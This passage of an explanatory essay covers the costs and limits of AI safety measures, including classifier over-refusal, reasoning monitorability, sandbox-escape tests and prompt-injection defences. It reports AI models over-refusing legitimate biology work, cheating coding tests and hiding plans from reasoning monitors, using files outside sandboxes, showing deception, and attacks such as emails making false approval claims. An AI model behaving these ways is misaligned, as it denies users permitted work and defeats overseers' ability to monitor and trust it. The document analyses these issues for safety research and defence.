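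Small error rates matter because almost everybody who uses a chatbot is harmless. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a classifier that wrongly stops 0.38% of harmless requests stops 38 of them for every malicious one it receives, and a classifier that wrongly stops 0.05% stops five.

The loss of capability from safety measures can grow again as models become more dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and kept Claude Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards, for approved organisations. The loss in Fable came mainly from classifiers that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models, rather than from the model's training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reported very low rates of unnecessary refusal on prompts about wellbeing, bias and the company's general usage rules.

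According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Building a classifier that could tell a dangerous question from a blood test result would have delayed the launch by weeks or months, so Anthropic accepted more over-refusal. In August, an improved classifier cut the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85%. To build it, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define a dangerous request, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on them.

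The remaining blocks include most professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design. Some vaccine research, for instance, requires growing the germ the vaccine targets. If a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker send the same words, a classifier that sees only the words has to treat them alike. This limit is a matter of logic, like the one on the server in Oslo that had no way to get the new ticket price. But it disappears once the developer knows who is asking, and Anthropic's verification programs for biologists and security teams supply that information.

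Outside testers had trouble measuring what Fable 5's safeguards cost. *Fable* requests that the classifiers flagged went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or got no answer at all, depending on the settings. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* gives two sets of scores from the testing company Vals AI:

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers the blocked questions | Blocked questions count as failures |
|---|---|---|
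| Vals Index (a range of economically useful tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The safeguards lower the model's score by a fifth of a point on the index and almost 38 points on the science test. Both figures are right, so a single number for the alignment tax can mislead. The safeguards would have given a biologist good reason to use another model, even though an accountant would hardly have noticed them.

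Safeguards can also reduce users' privacy and trust. Fable 5 came with a rule that Anthropic keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests rather than hand over secret questions. Anthropic has since announced a system that does the monitoring inside a customer's own infrastructure. Another safeguard, which operated without telling users, limited the model's help with building advanced AI models. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but a user who gets a poor answer under such a rule can't tell whether the model is incapable or restricted. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised, made the restriction visible and warned of more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

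### One model with and without safeguards

The next versions allow a cleaner comparison. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Any difference between their scores should therefore come from the safeguards or from chance.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on research tasks. The 0.7-point gap may be noise. It is also much smaller than the 22-point gain over Fable 5.1, which scored 52.6% on the same test with its safeguards on.

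The gap had been wider two months earlier. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the 5.1 models, reports that by Anthropic's own figures, cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The two gaps come from different tests, so they don't by themselves show that the safeguards now reduce capability less. The number of blocked requests is better evidence. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks about 40%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, the tradeoff curve between safety and capability moved again. The price to customers also fell, from $10 to $8 per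 million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens.

For the fields that the safeguards cover, Anthropic published scores only for Mythos. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws and scored 85.1% on designing proteins that bind to a target. Members of the public who ask Fable for such work will often get an answer from an older Opus model. This loss of capability is deliberate, because a safeguard against dangerous work in biology has to make the product worse at some biology, but it also affects cancer researchers without special access.

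The comparison also leaves out most of what people mean by alignment, which is training a model to behave well. Fable and Mythos went through the same training, so any skill it removed is missing from both. To measure that loss, Anthropic would have to publish scores for a version that had all the other training but was not trained to behave well.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

Developers can also give up some capability for safety by not using a useful training method. Reasoning models often write down what they are about to do, and a second model can read this text and raise an alarm. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

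*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, examines what developers give up to keep a model's reasoning useful for monitoring. The model in the study had learned to cheat at programming tasks, for example by making a test end early instead of fixing the code. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of this cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%.

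Baker and colleagues then penalised the model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With a little of this training, the model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but with more of it, the model went back to cheating and stopped writing down its plans. They advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning text, even though that means giving up some improvement, a loss they called a "monitorability tax".

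A second OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), described the tradeoff in terms of computing power. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can be as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, and easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power to reach the same answer. A developer can calculate the extra computing power in advance and decide whether to use it.

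AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found in pre-release tests that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. If models come to do more of their thinking outside the readable text, developers who want to monitor them may have to give up more speed or skill than they do now. But no one has proved that a very capable model must be unreadable, or that a safe model must be weak.

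### Generality, agency and alignment

A bolder claim has circulated among people who write about AI alignment. It holds that an AI system can fully excel at only two of three things:

- generality, which means that it can handle many kinds of task;
- agency, which means that it chooses and pursues goals on its own over time;
- alignment, which means that it does what people want and value.

A question-answering system with no power to act can be general and aligned. A chess program or a self-driving car can be agentic and aligned because its job is narrow. Supporters of the trilemma argue that a system with neither limit is hard to align. They offer this as a conjecture rather than a law, and accept that better techniques might overcome the difficulty.

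When people first made such arguments, chatbots that mostly answered questions were good examples of the first pair, but the leading models of 2026 are not. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and to coordinate more than a thousand subsidiary agents. It also does financial analysis, designs electronic devices and has solved open problems in physics. If the conjecture holds even roughly, a system this general and agentic should be getting visibly worse at alignment.

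Capability and one aspect of alignment improved together between Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic tested the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computer environment that an agent is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of test scenarios, while Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The newer model is also better at nearly everything Anthropic measured.

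Some of the drop from 39% to 3.1% could reflect the model getting better at recognising tests. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In AISI's own tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, so those tests reveal little about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

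Suspicion of being tested probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% on the same sandbox test although it voiced suspicion less often. However, a model can suspect a test without writing so, which again raises the problem of whether its reasoning can be read. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report, tentatively agreed with the company that the risk from misalignment remained low. AISI states more bluntly that alignment is not solved for AI systems in general, and cites recent incidents in which agents didn't behave as intended, including one during its own testing.

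OpenAI's experience is less encouraging than the sandbox figures. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The model reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, which are failures the conjecture would predict in a more capable agent. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The visible effect was a delay of weeks, and customers still got a general agent.

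Fable's safeguards offer little support for the conjecture, even though Anthropic made the public version less general for safety. The safeguards are classifiers that mainly stop people from misusing the model. They don't improve the model's own aims, and Mythos has the same aims without most of these classifiers.

Whether the conjecture holds up depends on how strictly "fully" is read. No existing system is perfectly general, perfectly agentic or perfectly aligned, so none could be a counterexample to the exact version. The approximate version says that more of two of these properties means less of the third. The change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is evidence against that version, to the extent that the tests can be trusted. Nobody has yet built an agent that people could safely trust with every decision. Doing so may take better ways of training agents or of checking them, and the conjecture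 gives no reason to think either is impossible.

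## Defending AI agents against planted instructions

An agent with good aims can still do harm if it takes orders from the wrong person. In prompt injection, somebody plants text in an email, web page or other material that an AI system reads, and the system follows it as an instruction. Some security researchers argue that developers can't stop this completely without making agents much less useful. Their arguments include a design rule that states when it stops applying, a computer-checked theorem, and a proof about claims an agent can't verify.

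### Where the problem comes from

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any email it is asked to summarise as one sequence of tokens. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models can't reliably use an instruction's source to judge how much weight it deserves. Developers can't simply stop models from following instructions, because following instructions is what makes them useful.

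Simon Willison, a programmer, was one of the people who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack on websites that mix their own database commands with text typed by visitors. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but a standard language model receives instructions and other text through the same input.

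Prompt injection usually harms the user, who may only have asked for a summary. Jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules, mostly embarrasses the developer.

### Two out of three, for now

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into sending out private data. In the weeks before Willison's post, researchers had demonstrated such attacks on products from Microsoft, GitHub and GitLab. Companies usually responded by blocking the agent's way of sending data out, which stops the theft even if the agent still follows the planted instructions.

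Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this warning into a rule for developers. The name comes from a 2019 guideline for Google's Chromium browser. According to Willison, that guideline lets code have at most two of untrusted input, an unsafe programming language and high privileges. Meta's rule is that within one session an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
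- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes things or communicates with the outside world.

Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads new mail, looks through the user's inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a spam email could direct it to forward private messages to a stranger. The developer can prevent this by giving up any one of them:

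- Without A, the bot reads mail only from trusted senders.
- Without B, it runs in a test environment with no real inbox.
- Without C, it sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

Each option has a price. A shop, for example, would have little use for an email assistant that can't read messages from new customers.

This is a design rule that resembles a trilemma, but Meta doesn't claim that the three properties can't coexist. The rule applies "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Even before then, an agent may have all three if a person approves its actions or another reliable check is in place.

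The rule also offers less protection than its name suggests. Willison, posting as simonw (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that an agent with properties A and C can do damage without any private data. For instance, a hijacked research assistant could send spam. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences of prompt injection and warns that a design that follows it can still fail, for example when a user approves a warning without thinking.

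That last failure seems to be common. Willison reports a 2026 study by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. The researchers replaced one of its requests with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, which it sells as part of the product, would have blocked 89% of those commands. If these figures are typical, an exception for agents with a human supervisor is much weaker than it sounds.

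Removing a property can also be harder than it looks. Claude's tool for reading web pages could open only certain addresses, a limit meant to stop planted text from making it send data to an attacker's address. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had found a loophole and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then closed the loophole. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, restricts outgoing requests more broadly, but it doesn't stop planted text from distorting an answer. OpenAI's security chief said the mode was meant for people at high risk, since it makes ChatGPT less useful.

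### A theorem about filters

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, give a reason to think that for one kind of defence, Meta's "until" will never arrive. They consider a filter that reads each prompt before the model does and passes on either the same prompt or a rewritten one. Every prompt has a risk score that varies smoothly from prompt to prompt, and a prompt is safe if its score is below some threshold. Their theorem is that no filter has all of these properties:

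- Continuity: nearly identical prompts get nearly identical rewrites.
- Utility preservation: the filter leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- Completeness: every prompt that comes out is safe.

This is a trilemma in the strict sense, because any two of the three properties are possible together. A filter that does nothing is continuous and preserves utility. One that replaces every prompt with the same harmless sentence is continuous and complete. One that replaces only unsafe prompts with that sentence preserves utility and is complete, but it isn't continuous, because its behaviour jumps at the threshold.

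The proof needs one more assumption, which is that the space of prompts is connected, meaning roughly that it is all in one piece. It then goes as follows:

1. Suppose a series of prompts that the filter leaves unchanged gets closer and closer to some prompt z. By continuity, the outputs must approach the filter's output for z. But the outputs are the prompts themselves, which approach z, so the filter leaves z unchanged too. A set that contains all its limits in this way is called closed.
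2. The set of safe prompts is open, which means that every safe prompt has some room around it where all prompts are safe. This is because risk varies smoothly and safe prompts are strictly below the threshold.
3. In a connected space, a set can't be both open and closed unless it is empty or contains everything. Some prompts are safe and some aren't, so the safe set isn't closed. Some series of safe prompts therefore approaches a prompt z that isn't safe.
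4. Risk stays below the threshold all along the series, so z can't be above it. Since z isn't safe either, its risk is exactly at the threshold.
5. The filter leaves all the safe prompts in the series unchanged, so by step 1 it leaves z unchanged. An unsafe prompt has come through.

Bhatt and colleagues checked the theory in Lean, in 46 files with about 360 theorems. That is very good evidence that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Lean can't check whether real prompts form a connected space, or whether anyone needs a continuous filter.

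### Two small examples

The theorem guarantees only a failure exactly at the threshold, and a simple example shows how little that can mean. Let each prompt be a number from 0 to 1, with a risk equal to the number and a threshold of 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues use this same line of numbers to show why continuity matters, but they don't consider the following filter:

output = min(x, 0.5)

If each prompt is represented by a number, and prompts below 0.5 are safe, a filter can lower every number above 0.5 to 0.5. This filter is continuous and changes no safe prompt. Its only unsafe output is 0.5 itself, although every prompt from 0.5 upwards ends there. No engineer could measure the difference between "below 0.5" and "at most 0.5", yet if we count 0.5 as safe, the filter has all three properties and the impossibility disappears.

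A filter can also make every output safe if it is allowed to change the risk scores of safe prompts slightly. With a safety threshold of 0.5, the filter min(x, 0.49) caps every score at 0.49 and changes the scores of safe prompts by less than 0.01. Bhatt and colleagues write that the impossibility survives when a filter preserves risk scores only approximately, but for that case they prove only that some output has a risk of at least the threshold minus the tolerance. In this example that bound is 0.49, which is safe.

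The impossibility comes back if the safe region has a hole in it. Suppose prompts are the points of a disc with a radius of 1, and the risk is 1 at the centre and falls steadily to 0 at the rim. Keep the threshold at 0.5 and count it as safe. The unsafe prompts now fill a round hole in the middle, with safe prompts all around. (This example isn't in the paper either.)

A continuous filter that leaves the safe ring unchanged can't move every prompt out of the hole. It would have to pull everything in the hole to the hole's edge while the edge stays still, like pulling a drum skin onto its rim without tearing it. The no-retraction theorem, a standard result in topology, rules this out. The filter's outputs must include every point of the hole, even the most dangerous prompt at the centre. If they missed one point, we could push all the outputs inside the hole away from that point to the edge,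 and the two steps together would do what the theorem forbids.

For example, if prompts are points on a line and only those up to 0.4 and from 0.6 upward are safe, the filter leaves 0.4 and 0.6 unchanged. If the filter is continuous, its outputs must then include every unsafe value in between.

The shape of the safe region can matter much more than the point at the threshold. A continuous filter can push dangerous prompts back to the region's border if they lie at one end of the space, but not if they lie in pockets among harmless ones. Nobody has mapped real prompts well enough to tell which arrangement is closer to reality, though harmful requests often have harmless neighbours on several sides.

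### How steep the risk must be

Bhatt and colleagues also have a stronger theorem, under which some outputs stay strictly above the threshold. It requires the risk to rise steeply. Let z be the prompt at the threshold that the filter leaves unchanged, and x another prompt at a distance d from it. Two numbers describe the filter:

- K is the most by which it can multiply the distance between two prompts.
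- ℓ is the most that risk changes per unit of distance when the filter moves a prompt.

After filtering, x is at most Kd away from z. It has therefore moved by at most (K + 1)d, and its risk has fallen by at most ℓ(K + 1)d. If x started out further above the threshold than that, it is still unsafe:

risk of x > threshold + ℓ(K + 1)d

For this to happen close to z, risk must rise there at a rate of more than ℓ(K + 1). For the filter min(x, 0.5), K and ℓ are both 1, so risk would have to rise at a rate of more than 2, but it rises at a rate of only 1.

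More generally, the condition can't hold if the filter moves a prompt in the direction that changes risk fastest, because ℓ is then as large as the steepest slope. So the theorem applies only to filters that mostly move prompts in directions that change risk more slowly. The disc example doesn't depend on this condition, because every continuous filter that leaves the safe ring unchanged fails due to the hole.

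Bhatt and colleagues tested the stronger theorem on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. They arranged prompts on a grid by how indirect they were and how much they appealed to authority. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. Their main test used a filter that does nothing, and all 66 cells stayed unsafe, as expected. A second filter moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which risk fell. The theorem predicted that 3 cells would stay unsafe with this filter. Those 3 did, and 65 others were also unsafe.

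The paper also tested discontinuous filters, which can jump from one cell to another. With filters that could move a prompt one step on the grid, 55 cells stayed unsafe, but none did when the filters could move it eight steps. This result shows a way around the theorem and is the most useful one in the paper for somebody building a defence.

### From smooth spaces to real text

The main theorem doesn't apply directly to real text, because the space of texts consists of separate points and isn't connected. For example, there is no prompt halfway between "send" and "delete". Bhatt and colleagues offer two replies to this problem.

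Some smooth surface always passes through a finite set of measured risk scores, and the theorem holds for any such surface. But the failure it guarantees may lie between the real prompts, at a point that corresponds to no text.

The other reply is a separate theorem for finite sets of prompts. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe, it must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. For example, if it turns a poisoned email into a clean one, it also leaves that clean email unchanged, so both come out identical. Bhatt and colleagues point out that this destroys information, because the model's input no longer shows that there was an attack. But a filter is supposed to make bad inputs identical to good ones, and a developer who wants a record can keep the original.

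The theorem is correct, but few people need what it rules out, and many real defences aren't filters of this kind. They may refuse a request, check what the model is about to do, or ask a person. Refusal isn't continuous, since one prompt may get an answer and a nearly identical one a refusal, but that is fine because a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Bhatt and colleagues list all these methods, along with training the model itself, as outside their theorem, and they reject the conclusion that defence is futile.

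### Claims an agent can't check

The theorem also assumes that a prompt has a definite risk, which a good enough filter could calculate. But the risk can depend on facts that aren't in the text. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of the department has approved it. The agent should pay if the refund really was approved, but if it wasn't, the same email is an attack.

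Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. On this theory, whether it is right to pass on information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker can then manipulate the agent without hiding a command in the text, by making a false claim about one of these factors that would make the action right if it were true.

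Their proof compares two situations that look the same to the agent after it has checked everything it can. In one of them the refund is legitimate and in the other it is fraudulent. The agent must pay with the same probability p in both, so

chance of paying the fraudster + chance of refusing the honest employee = p + (1 − p) = 1

An agent that pays 30% of the time has a 30% chance of paying the fraudster and a 70% chance of turning away the honest employee. At any payment rate, at least one of these errors has a probability of at least one half. The same limit applied to the server in Oslo.

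Unlike the Defense Trilemma, this argument applies however the defence works and doesn't assume that text is continuous. It also applies to agents that aren't language models, since a clerk with the same email and no telephone would do no better. The weak point is the premise that such pairs of situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that their theorem doesn't prove this for every use of an agent, and that more verification can remove the ambiguity. If the agent can look up the approval in the company's records, for example, it can tell the two situations apart. They also predict, plausibly but without proof, that unverifiable claims will become more common as agents get more autonomy, because attackers can invent new kinds of claim and each method of checking covers only some of them.

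An agent that has to guess can at least take account of the cost of each error. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, work out when it is better to discard a suspicious passage than to use it. The agent should discard it if the probability of an attack is greater than

cost of losing a genuine passage / (cost of losing a genuine passage + cost of a successful attack)

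If losing a genuine message costs $10 and a successful attack costs $990, the agent should discard any message with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. A translation program that can't send money faces much smaller losses from an attack, so it should keep nearly every message.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments show how easily false claims can fool current agents. An attacking model wrote emails to an assistant whose user had asked only for summaries, and revised them after each failure. The original emails got the assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to send an email without permission less than 1% of the time. With revisions, the attacking model succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The best of the revised emails also worked on three other models, in 63% to 93% of cases.

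However, the obvious remedy was to ask the user first, and the assistant had been told to send whatever it judged appropriate without asking. Clear limits helped a lot in another of their tests, where a colleague's email combined an authorised request with an unauthorised one to email someone outside the company. GPT-5.4 sent the outside email in 34% of cases, but never did so once the user had said that such emails needed approval. For the older GPT-5.2, the rate fell from 65% to 12%.

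### Security and usefulness together

If the only measure of a defence is how often attacks succeed, an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score. Several studies from 2026 therefore measure security and usefulness together.

Hermon and colleagues point out that the right way to treat a sentence depends on the task. Suppose a product review includes an instruction to ignore the other reviews. A translation program should translate that sentence like any other, while a program that summarises the reviews mustn't obey it. Their benchmark has 1,168 examples in which obeying the planted text, handling it as data and ignoring it lead to different outputs. They call a model secure if it rarely obeys the text, and faithful if it rarely ignores it.

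None of the 48 configurations tested did well on both fidelity and security. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 96.5% for fidelity but only 47.8% for security. SecAlign, a version of it with extra training to ignore instructions in data, scored 71.0% for fidelity and 99.3% for security.

That looks like a clear trade-off, but it comes partly from the definition of fidelity. A model that obeys the planted text and never does its task counts as faithful, because it hasn't ignored the text. The share of outputs that handled the text correctly as data gives a different picture. These are the results for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B:

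| Defence | Obeyed the text | Ignored it | Handled it as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

(The rows don't add up to 100%, because a model can obey the text and also handle it as data, and some outputs fit none of the descriptions.)

By this measure, SecAlign improved both security and usefulness, while DefensiveTokens, another defence, improved security but reduced usefulness. Hermon and colleagues then trained SecAlign further, with examples that rewarded handling the text as data. On an editing task outside this training, the share of correctly handled text rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, and the model still obeyed less than 1% of the planted instructions. A modest amount of extra training therefore improved the trade-off between security and usefulness, but only for fixed attacks that didn't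 adapt to the defence.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tested agents on longer jobs in shopping, software projects and daily life. In all 60 tasks the agent has to change its plan along the way, and it meets at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks it to log in first. A defence that ignores every outside instruction will therefore fail. These are some of their results:

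| Model | Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | ProtectAI, which screens incoming text | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | DRIFT, which makes a plan and can revise it | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 10.0% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |

Most of the defences Li and colleagues tested either let too many attacks through or made the agent much less useful. SecAlign again improved on both measures. The models are old by now, and the researchers chose them partly because newer ones had probably been trained on this style of attack. They also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which ruled out one of the methods Meta's rule relies on.

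However, results on fixed attacks can be badly misleading. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares SecAlign with a new method, using attacking models trained to defeat particular defences. A language model has many attention heads, which determine how much each token influences the processing of another. In the new method, software outside the model labels each token as trusted or untrusted, and each head learns how much to reduce its attention to untrusted tokens. This gives the model something like the separate channel that databases have. For Llama 3.3 70B, the method trains only 46,080 numbers and leaves the model's 70 billion parameters unchanged.

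| Test of Llama 3.3 70B | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn: tasks completed without an attack | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| Success rate of the strongest trained attacker | 99% | 82% | 1% |

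On AgentDojo, an older and simpler benchmark, both SecAlign and the new method made the agent more secure and more useful, so security and usefulness don't always conflict. On AgentDyn, the agent kept all of its usefulness with SecAlign but lost almost half of it with the new method. However, an attacker trained against SecAlign defeated it, while one trained against the new method had little success.

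Small differences between such tables are weak evidence. Li and colleagues found that undefended Llama completed 10.0% of tasks on AgentDyn, while Shilov and colleagues found that it completed 33.7%. SecAlign's gain in usefulness is therefore 45 points in one study and 8 in the other.

SecAlign also causes problems that these benchmarks don't measure. When Shilov and colleagues put five worked examples before each hard exam question, its accuracy was 16%, compared with 56% for ordinary Llama, because it often answered one of the examples instead. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave it emails that invited a reply or claimed permission for one, although the user had asked only for a summary, it replied to more than 85% of them, compared with about half for ordinary Llama. Training against one kind of planted text had apparently made the model worse at staying within its task.

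### Separating commands from data

Developers can build an agent so that planted text has no control over what it does, instead of teaching the model to resist that text. CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind, turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads anything from outside, then follows that program to the end. Rules also limit where data may go. For example, the agent may create a calendar event only if all the invitees are trusted. Planted text can still corrupt the information in a summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

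CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo and still completed many of the tasks. On AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL didn't complete a single task with any of the four models tested. CaMeL follows a fixed plan, so it was bound to fail on AgentDyn, where every task requires a new plan partway through. Li and colleagues count only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. How much CaMeL limits an agent therefore depends on how often the agent's work requires a new plan, which repairing software nearly always does and paying a known bill usually doesn't.

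*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper led by NVIDIA researchers, argues that general-purpose agents have to be able to change their plans, because even a missing piece of software can stop a fixed one. But text from outside can then influence the new plan. The paper proposes that a separate model approve each change, seeing only a short, structured description of it and never the raw web page. An attacker would then have much less room to manipulate the approving model. This is a sensible compromise, but the paper offers it as a direction for research and doesn't test it.

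Xiang and colleagues also accept that some decisions need a person. If a user asks for a summary of "urgent" emails, only the user knows what counts as urgent. If a web page recommends installing a package that looks relevant, software may have no way to tell whether the package is malicious. They think even a perfect model couldn't settle such cases alone, which agrees with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof.

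### Has the Rule of Two expired?

In August 2026 Anthropic published a result that, taken at face value, nearly meets Meta's condition. Willison reports that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 72 prompt injection scenarios with the automatic check switched on. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. An Anthropic engineer suggested that the announcement could have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta".

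This is much better than anything an agent could do in 2025, but it doesn't yet prove that the agent is reliable. If 4% of possible scenarios would defeat the agent, a random sample of 72 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. Attackers also don't choose scenarios at random. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, a standard set of fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, but an attacker trained against it succeeded 36% of the time.

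Willison has long argued that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because an attacker will keep looking for the other 1%. He would like independent confirmation of Anthropic's result, and he doubts that any automatic check could catch a malicious software package that a project's own instructions say to install. In the meantime, he prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

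## Certifying that an AI system is aligned

Willison doubts the attack tests because an agent that has resisted 720 planted instructions may still obey the next one. For some software, engineers can go beyond testing and use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. They can prove, for example, that a sorting program puts every possible list in order. A formal certificate of alignment would prove that an AI system does what people want on every input it could receive. Several papers argue that no such certificate is possible, and most of them rely on Turing's result about the halting problem.

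### Why no program can judge every program

Turing's proof starts by assuming that a program H can take the text of any program, along with an input, and always determine correctly whether that program will eventually stop on that input. A programmer could then write another program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and can't exist.

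In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. (Properties of the program's text, such as its number of lines, can be easy to check.) Harming people is a property of behaviour. Given any program P, we can write a new one that runs P in isolation and then does something harmful if P stops. The new program harms people exactly when P stops, so anyone who could tell whether any given program is harmful could solve the halting problem.

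These theorems rule out a checker that always finishes and is right about every program. A checker could still pass only the programs it can prove harmless and reject the rest. It would never pass a harmful program, but it would reject some harmless ones.

### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

The program that runs P and then does harm comes from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021). They used it to argue that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far cleverer than the best human minds.

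In Alfonseca and colleagues' model, a program receives the state of the world as input and acts on the world. Containing it means stopping it whenever it would harm people and letting it act whenever it wouldn't, which requires predicting harm in every case. Because a superintelligence is only one program, they also need to assume that it must be able to run any program a computer can run, and that the world may present it with any of them. Predicting what the superintelligence will do then includes predicting what every possible program will do.

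The paper's title claims more than the theorem supports. Under this definition, a control system fails if it ever blocks a harmless action. The proof doesn't rule out a stricter system that keeps people safe but also blocks many harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that complete isolation would waste most of the machine's benefits, but that doesn't make containment impossible. They also accept that approximate methods may get the error rate arbitrarily low, though never to zero. They note that nobody has proved that opening an app on a phone won't launch nuclear missiles, and people use their phones anyway. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

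A problem with no general solution can still be solved completely for a limited set of cases, as the busy beaver problem shows. A busy beaver is a very simple program that starts with a blank tape and writes the most marks of any program of its size that eventually stops. No method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021 the best known candidate with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had settled whether about 40 other five-state programs would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the candidate was a busy beaver. Each larger size needs new ideas, as undecidability implies.

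The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge made a similar point within weeks of the paper's publication. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the theorem to the fact that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, even though people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have proved that a whole operating system meets its specification. CSER answers the bridging assumption by arguing that engineers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs.

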